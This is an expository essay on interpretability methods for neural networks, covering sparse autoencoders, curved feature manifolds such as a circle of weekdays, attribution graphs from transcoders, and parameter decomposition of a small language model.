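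A high score proves that a network is sensitive to how pieces are arranged, but not that it combines them non-additively. A formula that only adds could also tell the two arrangements apart if the points it gave each piece depended on position, for instance by counting a long grey shape towards "elephant" only if it hangs at the front. The attention experiments make this an unlikely account of DINOv2, because such a formula would not require distant patches to exchange information in the middle layers. But the experiments did not measure interactions between pieces, which would require masking pieces separately and together, as Kang and colleagues did with words.

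### What has been formalised

The anagrams define a holistic capacity exactly, because they specify the images, the correct answers and the score. But two networks with the same score might rely on different pieces or on different relations between the pieces. Similarly, partial information decomposition turns one sense of "more than the parts" into a number, but the number does not identify the rule that combines the parts, and researchers disagree about how to calculate it.

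The ablations are more informative than the scores because they show which parts of a network matter. They are also evidence against complete inseparability, because restricting attention did much less harm in the early blocks of DINOv2 than in the middle ones. But they don't show what the middle blocks compute. Nobody could use the results on anagrams to write a similar circuit by hand, as one researcher did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. That would require an account of what information patches pass to one another in the middle blocks, and how the network turns a trunk in the right place into evidence for an elephant. One could test such an account by using it to predict which new rearrangements the network will get wrong.

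## Representations that are curved shapes rather than separate directions

A decomposition can reconstruct a network's activations exactly and still leave out something that needed explaining. Sparse autoencoders describe activations as sums of separate directions, but a list of directions may not show how the things they represent, such as the days of the week, are related.

### Seven days on a circle

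Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring days are 360 ÷ 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. We can describe the points with seven features, one for each day, or with two coordinates.

| Day | Active feature | Angle | Two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1st | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 2nd | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 3rd | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
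| Thursday | 4th | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 5th | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 6th | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 7th | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

An SAE with one direction for each day reconstructs every point exactly, because each direction matches that day's point on the circle, such as (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday. But the features' activations don't encode the order of the days. Going from Monday to Tuesday switches one feature off and another on, and so does going from Monday to Thursday, even though Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday on the circle and 1.95 from Thursday.

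The order of the days matters when we describe what a network does with them. With seven features, "three days later" takes seven rules (if Monday, then Thursday, and so on), and "two days later" takes another seven. With coordinates, "three days later" is a single rotation of 3 × 51.4 = 154.3 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y). The rotation takes Tuesday to Friday, and Friday back round to Monday. The seven-feature description therefore loses the order, which is worth explaining, and measuring reconstruction error could not detect this loss.

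Real language models contain such circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the representations of the starting day varied most within one plane, where they formed a circle. Researchers call a feature that needs several coordinates at once *multi-dimensional*, and the curve or surface on which its values lie a *manifold*.

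A model that represents weekdays as a circle doesn't necessarily add days by rotating that circle. GPT-2 has circular representations too, but it can't do calendar arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama represents weekdays and months as circles where they occur in the prompt, but answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by base-10 addition. The same 28 neurons do the addition for weekdays, months and hours. They use number features that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, rather than every 7 days or 12 months. These number features are themselves circular, according to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire. So the model does compute with shapes, but someone who had seen only the circle of weekdays would have guessed the wrong computation.

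### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a more general picture of activations than the usual one. They treat each pattern of activations as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds, and a single direction is then the simplest kind of manifold. An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

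- In *compact capture*, the same few directions are active at every point and their strengths serve as coordinates. The number of directions matches the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which for a circle is two.
- In *shattering*, each direction covers its own stretch of the curve, as the seven day features do.
- In *dilution*, several overlapping directions are active at each point, the set changes gradually along the curve, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

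The researchers' artificial data combined circles, spheres, Möbius strips and other known shapes. SAEs captured the shapes compactly only when the researchers chose the right limit on how many directions could be active at once. With a looser limit, the SAEs spread the shapes across more directions.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained about 85% of the variance or more. For each of several quantities, including temperature, age, year and colour, they selected the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. They conclude that the SAEs were diluting the shapes across many features. For years, some features responded to the last digit,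 and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that was active at one end of the curve and one about extreme heat that was active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the model has a scale running from cold to hot.

Making a sparse autoencoder (SAE) larger may not help it find rarer features, because it can use the extra directions to cut a common manifold into finer slices. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) assumes that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that an SAE's error on a feature falls as 1/n^β when it uses *n* directions for that feature. If β is smaller than α, the number of features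 that an SAE with N directions finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, doubling the SAE's size would add only about 66% more features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, since nobody knows the true values of α and β. The outcome depends on the shapes of the manifolds. SAEs trained on points all at the same distance from the centre kept improving as they divided the shape more finely, but when the distance also varied, the improvement soon stopped. If real manifolds vary in this way, larger SAEs should keep finding new features.

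### Recovering the shape afterwards

A good defence of SAEs is that any SAE that rebuilds the activations accurately must have preserved their shape somewhere. In the example of the week, the shape is in the SAE's decoder, where the directions for neighbouring days are still 51.4 degrees apart, so sorting the seven directions by angle recovers the order of the days. Fel, Kowal and Byun therefore say, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that SAEs fragment the geometry more than they lose it.

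To recover a shape, a researcher first has to find which of tens of thousands of features belong together. The angles between the features' directions are a poor guide. The directions for Monday and Thursday belong to the same circle but are 154.3 degrees apart, so a program that groups directions pointing the same way could easily separate them. Under compact capture, directions that belong to the same shape may be at right angles.

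Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they are active. They record only whether each feature is on or off, and fit an Ising model to this data. The model assigns each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if the two are on together more often than their separate frequencies and their links with other features would predict, and negative if they are on together less often. Compact capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. A program then groups strongly coupled features, whether the coupling is positive or negative, and checks whether each group occupies only a few dimensions.

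In a comparison on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the groups. A simpler measure of how often features were active together also did so, but angles between decoder directions did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

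Bhalla and colleagues also found that different SAEs agreed little when compared feature by feature, but strongly when their activations were compared along one manifold. Many sets of slices can cover the same curve, which may explain why separately trained SAEs find different features. This supports the defence, since it suggests that the features are partly arbitrary and the shape is not. But Bhalla and colleagues call recovering the shapes after training an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to parts of several shapes, which makes the groups of features harder to separate.

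### Looking for subspaces from the start

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, avoid the regrouping by training directions in *blocks*. In their block-sparse featurizers, each block is active or inactive as a unit, and only a few can be active at once. The coordinates in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. They show both how strongly the concept is present (the length of the vector they form) and which version of it is present (their position within the block), whereas an ordinary SAE shows only the strength.

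On artificial sums of known shapes, the blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This test favours blocks because the researchers built the data to fit the method's assumption. Activations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, are a fairer test. On these, the researchers counted the bits needed to describe the activations to a fixed accuracy, much as Gauderis and colleagues count the length of an explanation. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

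Most of the saving comes from using fewer bits to specify what is active. Suppose a featurizer has 1,000 blocks of three directions each, and ten blocks are active. Specifying those ten blocks takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 separate ones takes about 239 bits. Both descriptions then use 30 numbers, one for each active direction.

Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each neuron that Olah and colleagues studied responds to curves at a limited range of angles, but one block covered every angle. As Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's activity traced a loop. They split the loop into components that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which together account for 89% of the block's variance. The component that repeats twice is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside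 down, which explains why some of the neurons respond to both.

Slicing a shape into pieces can make an explanation longer, but the explanation can still be useful, because the account in terms of neurons was enough for a researcher to write a similar circuit by hand. A block specifies the plane that contains a circle but not the circle itself, so researchers still have to plot the points and recognise what they form.

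### How a model counts to the end of a line

The shape of a representation explains more when we also know how the network uses it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out both the shape and its use for one task, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text whose lines all have the same maximum width and must predict when a line will break. The model receives tokens, which differ in length, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

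The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A weighted sum of activations also accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a researcher who tried only that would have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction. Ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers, cover the curve in overlapping stretches.

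The extra dimensions make the comparison with the line's width possible. Attention scores a query against a key by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, the score would be their product, which grows with either one and has no peak where they match. With a count of 40, a width of 100 would score higher than a width of 45, although only the second line is nearly full. Points on a circle behave differently. For angles *p* and *q*, the score is

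cos p cos q + sin p sin q = cos(p − q),

which is highest when the angles are equal. A head that first rotates the count by a small fixed amount will therefore respond most when the width is slightly greater than the count.

The model's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others use different offsets, and together they determine the number remaining accurately. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

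Interventions support this account. The researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also used the account to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a place to start counting from. Inserting "@@" in ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

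Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten features and the curve are both true descriptions of the same thing. They call the difference a *complexity tax*, because the features break one rotation into many interactions between pairs of features. But the features also made the discovery possible. The researchers' first attempts without them failed because they didn't know to look for the count and the width separately. Crosscoders of different sizes also divided the curve into much the same stretches, so Michaud and colleagues' fear that larger ones would keep dividing it more finely did not come true here. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar features in other models, but reports that automatically written labels often miss their role in counting.

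The method is not yet general. Gurnee and colleagues could draw the curve because they knew which number to vary. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as predicting the next word, they relied on features alone.

### Steering along a curve

If a network uses the curved shape of a representation, moving its activations along the curve should work better than moving them in a straight line. On the circle of weekdays, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where no day is represented, while the arc passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

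In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve in activation space with steering in a straight line, using language models and a video model. Steering along the curve moved the models' outputs through a natural sequence. Straight-line steering passed through regions that the models' activations do not normally occupy, and produced unnatural outputs. The researchers also searched for interventions that would make the outputs change naturally, and found that these followed the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for steering along the curve when they steered the distribution of a model's predictions.

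The reverse test is the stronger evidence, because the researchers did not build the curve into the search. But these experiments show where a model behaves normally, and a model can behave normally along a curve without using its continuity. Bhalla and colleagues moved a model's activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday and saw the probabilities of the two words change smoothly. That would also happen if the model had only seven separate states, since its output probabilities change gradually with its activations. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested the arcs between weekdays and found little evidence that points on them represent anything in the model. It describes the weekdays as seven spokes, not a continuous ring. Seven features therefore describe the weekdays better than they would describe temperature, although they still omit the order of the spokes.

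### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a broader objection to lists of directions in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but questions the strong hypothesis that they represent nearly all features this way and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. If the strong hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe a network completely, and researchers could check a model for safety by going through the catalogue.

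Smith gives three reasons for doubt. The first is that a longer list of features can be a worse explanation. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features describe it. An SAE with spare capacity may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so has no number system. In the extreme case, an SAE with a direction for every example would reconstruct them all without explaining anything. Giving each day of the week its own feature has the same fault.

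The second is that researchers usually interpret a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it, but some directions may make sense only through their role in a computation. A program's loop counter, for instance, may not correspond to anything in the program's input. The experience of Gurnee and colleagues supports this. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on specially constructed texts.

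Smith's third reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without any internal state that stands for it. Dennett called this *tacit* representation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible sequences of moves. If it prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, it may have no internal state that represents the reason. A catalogue of what its internal states represent would then omit why it chose the move.

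The first objection does not apply to shapes, because a few coordinates on a shape replace many combinations. The second applies to shapes as much as to directions. So does the third, since a list of shapes is still a list of what a network represents. Neither of these two objections shows that AlphaZero can't be described formally, because its search is an explicit procedure that programmers wrote. Smith's argument therefore counts against explaining a network by listing its representations, but leaves open an explanation that also describes its computation.

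### Whether shapes answer the holist

The order of the days of the week is a holistic feature by a strict definition, because it belongs to the seven day features together and to none of them alone. Critics are right that reducing the representation to a list of separate feature activations loses this order, but two coordinates and a rotation describe it exactly. As with XOR, the feature seemed to resist analysis only because of how the representation was divided into parts.

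In another respect, replacing directions with shapes changes only what the parts are. Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues all assume that an activation is a sum of points from separate manifolds, though they present this as a working model and not as a fact about networks. A sum describes what is present, but not how one manifold affects what the network does with another. Even an exact description of the curves for character count and line width would not have revealed that Claude compares them. Gurnee and colleagues had to find the attention heads that do so. A holist who objects that adding up parts misses how they combine can therefore object to adding up shapes for the same reason.

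The assumption that the shapes are separate could also fail. Three of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found respond to the same range of counts, from about 20 to 45 characters. One is active whatever the line's width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full. The crosscoder may just have divided the curve this way, or the count's representation may depend on the width. Researchers could check by plotting the curve separately for each width. If the representation does depend on width, the model has one surface for count and width together instead of two curves, and the count is a part that changes with its context, as coffee does in Smolensky's example.

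## From a list of features to the computation that combines them

Describing what a network represents, whether as directions or as shapes, does not explain how the network combines these features. An AND gate and an XOR gate have the same two inputs, so a list of what each gate represents does not distinguish them.

Even the effect of a single part can be hard to guess from its activity. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image), they measured its activation and its *contribution*, the amount by which it raises or lowers the network's score for its top answer. Activations are never negative, but contributions can be, so a very active channel may lower that score. At every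 layer, fewer channels made a large contribution than were strongly active.

Training an SAE on the contributions instead of the activations produced groups of channels that tend to act together. When 2% of the channels were removed, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to black widow spiders, the network largely lost its ability to recognise those spiders but kept most of its other abilities. Such groups come closer to describing what the network does than a list of representations. But each group is still a sum, which does not show how the effect of one channel depends on the others.

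### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A *transcoder* is a small network like an SAE, except that it predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation and not just for the result. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders at Anthropic to draw *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the features that led to one output on one prompt:

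1. Train a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the ordinary layers, those between the attention layers. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt. Record which features are active, typically about a hundred per token, and how much each token attends to the others.
3. Build a copy of the model for this prompt only, with the features in place of the ordinary layers. Fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise activations at their recorded values, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
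4. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight of the connection. The products leading to a feature add up exactly to its total input, which counts only if it exceeds a threshold.
5. Delete the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
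6. Alter some of the remaining features in the original model, and check that the effects agree with the graph.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Features for rough magnitudes lead to "the sum is about 92". The two paths combine to give 95.

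The features for pairs of endings are needed for much the same reason that a single unit cannot compute XOR. Suppose a feature took its input directly from the two digits and were active whenever they add up to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input would be a term for the first digit plus a term for the second. Together, the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four terms as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that is active for both correct pairs must also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. Getting from two digits to their sum therefore takes an intermediate step, which the graph includes.

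When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 + 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The graph predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to.

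Fixing the attention patterns makes the sums exact but leaves out much of the integration. In Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit, a detector determines where a head attends and a classifier determines what it copies, so the result depends on the product of the two. A graph with fixed attention would show the classifier producing the whole effect and omit the detector. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar gap when they studied how a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Their method explains what the model does with the information that attention delivers, but not why attention delivers it.

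### Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder is a different network from the layers it replaces, so it may compute the same outputs in a different way. *Parameter decomposition* avoids this by splitting the model's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is already perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long and many of the neurons do several unrelated jobs. They looked instead for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any input. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the method stricter and applied it to a language model.

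Each part is a *rank-one* piece that responds to one direction in a layer's input and adds to one direction in its output. For example, a layer might turn two numbers, *x* and *y*, into 3*x* + *y* and *x* + 3*y*. We can split its weights into two such pieces.

| Piece | Responds to | Adds to first output | Adds to second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | 2(x + y) | 2(x + y) |
| B | x − y | x − y | −(x − y) |
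| Both | | 3x + y | x + 3y |

When *x* equals *y*, piece B adds nothing, so the layer needs only A. When *x* equals −*y*, it needs only B. If most inputs are of these two kinds, splitting the layer into A and B is better than splitting it into one piece per output, because each of these inputs would need both of the per-output pieces. For example, when two neurons store *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, A handles *p* and B handles *q*.

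A real table of weights can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces as follows:

1. Assign a large number of rank-one pieces to each table of weights, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact.
2. For every piece at every token, have a second network estimate how much the model needs that piece, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
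3. Remove the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, and measure how far the model's predictions move. Choose some of the removals at random, and have a search program choose others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce the damage, while keeping the number of needed pieces small.

The search for damaging removals, known as *adversarial ablation*, is the main addition to earlier versions of the method.

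### Why the worst combination matters

Suppose a model consists of a single weight, 2, and someone splits it into 2 + 2 − 2. They label one of the 2s as the mechanism for texts about sport, the other as the mechanism for texts about music, and the −2 as never needed. The pieces add up to the original weight. For a text about sport, we can delete the other two pieces and still get the right output, and the same goes for music. But combining the two mechanisms gives a weight of 4, which doubles the output for both kinds of text.

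Deleting only the −2 exposes this mistake, but deleting all the unneeded pieces together does not. Requiring that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination therefore tests whether separate explanations can be added together. If a decomposition meets this requirement, we can keep every piece that either of two inputs needs and still get the right output on both, because the extra pieces make no difference. We could then combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of a task, and perhaps eventually of the whole model.

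Explanations can be added in this sense even when the effects of the pieces are not additive. The pieces that an input needs may interact in any way, and the other pieces have no effect on the output for that input.

Nobody can test every combination of removals, and requiring the pieces to withstand all of them would be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. A search program could remove only the noise that pushes one way, so that the rest no longer cancels. Gross and colleagues had the same problem when their proofs had to assume that all the small errors reinforced one another. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate their pieces with a search that must use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it mostly finds faults that recur.

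Even so, longer searches found much more damaging patterns of removal. The divergence from the model's own predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Explanations that combine these pieces therefore hold only if the removals are not chosen too carefully. Bushnaq and colleagues propose asking which removals people would realistically make when they study or edit a model, but say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

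### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on ordinary text and code. They allowed the decomposition up to 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 main weight matrices. It used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. With all its pieces in place, the decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original.

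They compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four ordinary layers at once. For a given number of active parts, the pieces lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match the output of each layer. This comparison favours the pieces because they were trained to match the model's final predictions. Transcoders trained for that goal did as well or better, but only when they received the kind of input they were trained on. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations already altered by earlier transcoders. Swapping these inputs made their errors between 3 and 20 times larger, while the error of the pieces hardly changed. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which do not occur in the original model.

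The pieces also showed little of the feature splitting that is a problem in SAEs. As the number of available pieces rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features. The rule about combinations should have this effect, because a needless split leaves pieces that cause errors when they are switched on together.

Ordinary transcoders agreed more closely between training runs. The researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart from another run and measured how similar their directions were, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders that each cover one layer. Untrained pieces scored 0.13. The conditions evidently do not determine a single set of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many sets may be equally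 faithful. Explanatory pluralists would welcome this, but it weakens the claim that any one set consists of *the* mechanisms of the network.

### "It" followed by a form of "to be"

Parameter decomposition, unlike the graphs with fixed attention, applies to the weights that determine where a model attends. Researchers usually study the heads in an attention layer one at a time, but most of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found have weights in several heads. For example, one piece in the second layer is active at 97% of tokens, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them.

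The score that determines how much one word attends to an earlier one is a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query weights and one from the key weights. Each pair adds the product

(activation of the query piece at the later word) × (strength of the pair) × (activation of the key piece at the earlier word),

where the strength depends only on the two pieces, the head and the distance between the words. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs.

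In one of these pairs, the query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", and the key piece responds to "it". Their product, like the term 4ab in the mixed function, is large only when both words are present, so the pair integrates two words by an explicit rule. It works mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another.

The query piece would probably appear in a list of features as "linking verbs", because it is strongly active on most such verbs, in "she is" as well as "it is". But it is usually useful to the model only after "it", "there" or "here". The label would be accurate but would miss what the piece does, because the piece has no effect on attention without a suitable key earlier in the text.

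The rule also explains the detector's mistakes. A verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence because the score depends on the words and the distance between them, not on grammar. The pair also does not distinguish "it is raining" from "it is mine". Another key piece, which responds to "there" and "here" as well as "it", has partly the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the detector is useful because such constructions tend to introduce different kinds of text, but they did not trace how later layers use it.

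### Six pieces or 150

To follow a prediction through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs with pieces of weights in place of features. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the fewest pieces that kept this prediction and found six. Some carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the others connect "lost" with the kind of pronoun likely to follow.

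With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, higher than in the full model, so the six must leave out something that lowers it. When a search program chose damaging settings for the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph designed to withstand such settings needed 150 pieces and kept the probability at 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same weakness in much published research on circuits, because researchers typically check a circuit against only one way of removing everything else.

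A graph of 150 pieces is arguably large for one pronoun in a very small model, but explanations of different prompts share much of their content. Of the pieces in the princess graph, 95 recur at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown", which has 160 pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think even the larger graph explains the computation. Each arrow is a number that measures how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt. It does not show how that influence would change if other pieces changed, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. For the mixed function with both inputs on, arrows calculated this way would overestimate the total, as ablation does. Nobody could use them to recover the formula 2a + 3b + 4ab, which an explanation of the computation would have to supply.

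Part of this criticism does not apply to Anthropic's graphs. Their arrows add up exactly, and the rule at each feature is known, so anyone who accepts the fixed attention patterns can calculate what a change to one feature should do to the rest. Ameisen and colleagues made such changes in the original model, and the results generally matched the graphs in direction, though not always in size. Defenders can also point out that the method works at a useful scale, since Anthropic has released software that draws the graphs for openly available models with over a billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves consider attribution graphs a useful basic picture of how information flows.

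This defence is strongest for a single prompt, because a collection of graphs that are each correct for their own prompt does not automatically yield a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe how features combine on all prompts, using the weights between features directly. Many of the largest weights connected features that had no clear relation, and features can have large weights between them without ever being active together. Accounting for how often features are active together removed many of these connections, but also made some tiny weights look important.

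### Changing the computation by hand

If researchers have described a piece correctly, they should be able to change what it does and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but much less active on other colons. They replaced its output direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method using 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

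*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports a more demanding edit. It uses a version of the method that needs less computation, splitting only the weights that chosen inputs need and leaving the rest as one block. Python programmers conventionally write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of pieces specific to each phrase. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The pieces were not trained for such a swap, so this is good evidence that they connect each name with its abbreviation. But the phrases are short and memorised, which makes this an easy case, and the researchers tried the swap on only two pairs of pieces.

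They also tested whether separate explanations of two phrases combine into an explanation of both, using the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied. They decomposed the weights for the numpy phrase, for the pandas phrase and for both together. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched pieces from the separate ones: 18 from numpy only, 19 from pandas only and 32 from both. However, the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 pieces on these two phrases. With so few inputs, pieces that are always active together merge into one, so the number of pieces depends on the texts that researchers choose.

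### What the pieces may miss

Testing the worst combination of removals does not reveal every omission. If a model has two mechanisms for copying a word and either is enough, a decomposition can label one as needed and the other as unneeded. Removing the second then does no harm as long as the first remains. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to have two such mechanisms, and their decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. They found signs of the same problem when they decomposed a language model for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, but not for the numpy and pandas phrases. Someone who used an incomplete decomposition to delete a fact from a model might delete only one copy of it.

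Researchers also know little about how the pieces combine outside the attention scores. In an ordinary layer, many pieces feed into each neuron, so the effect of one piece can depend on all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should keep unrelated mechanisms from interfering, because interference would produce errors. As a first check, they estimated how often two pieces contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same token. Many of the large overlaps occurred within groups of related pieces or involved a few pieces that overlap with almost all the others. If this pattern holds up, the model is close to what Simon called nearly decomposable, and researchers could study the interactions group by group. They acknowledge that the estimate is crude, and it does not measure effects on the output.

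This gap matters more to the dispute than the others. The pieces add up to the weights, but the rule that turns the weights into behaviour is still the network's own arithmetic. The researchers have rewritten that arithmetic as a readable table of pairs for attention scores, but not yet for the ordinary layers.

The method also assumes that networks are modular, meaning that they don't use all their mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network without this property could not be decomposed into separable parts at all. The decomposition is trained to need few pieces, so finding only 205 per token does not show that the assumption is true. A better test is how well the model predicts using only those pieces. Its predictions are then about as good as those of the original model after roughly a tenth of its training. Much of what the model does is therefore separable in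 this way, but the abilities it gained later in training may not be.

The experiments are also limited in scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the four-layer model. Larger models might be more modular or less, and the present results don't show which.

Another approach is to impose a simple structure during training, by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero, and measure how much capability is lost. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that circuits in these weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well. But forcing more weights to zero made a model of a given size less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off between capability and interpretability, although it remained difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

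Separable parts do not necessarily require this much extra compute. Some of it is due to current chips, which are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Sparse weights are also a stricter requirement than separable parts. Researchers can isolate the parts of the detector for "it", even though it belongs to a dense model whose training did nothing to encourage sparse weights. A fairer test would decompose a sparse model and a dense model of equal ability, and compare how many parts each needs per token and how strongly those parts interact.

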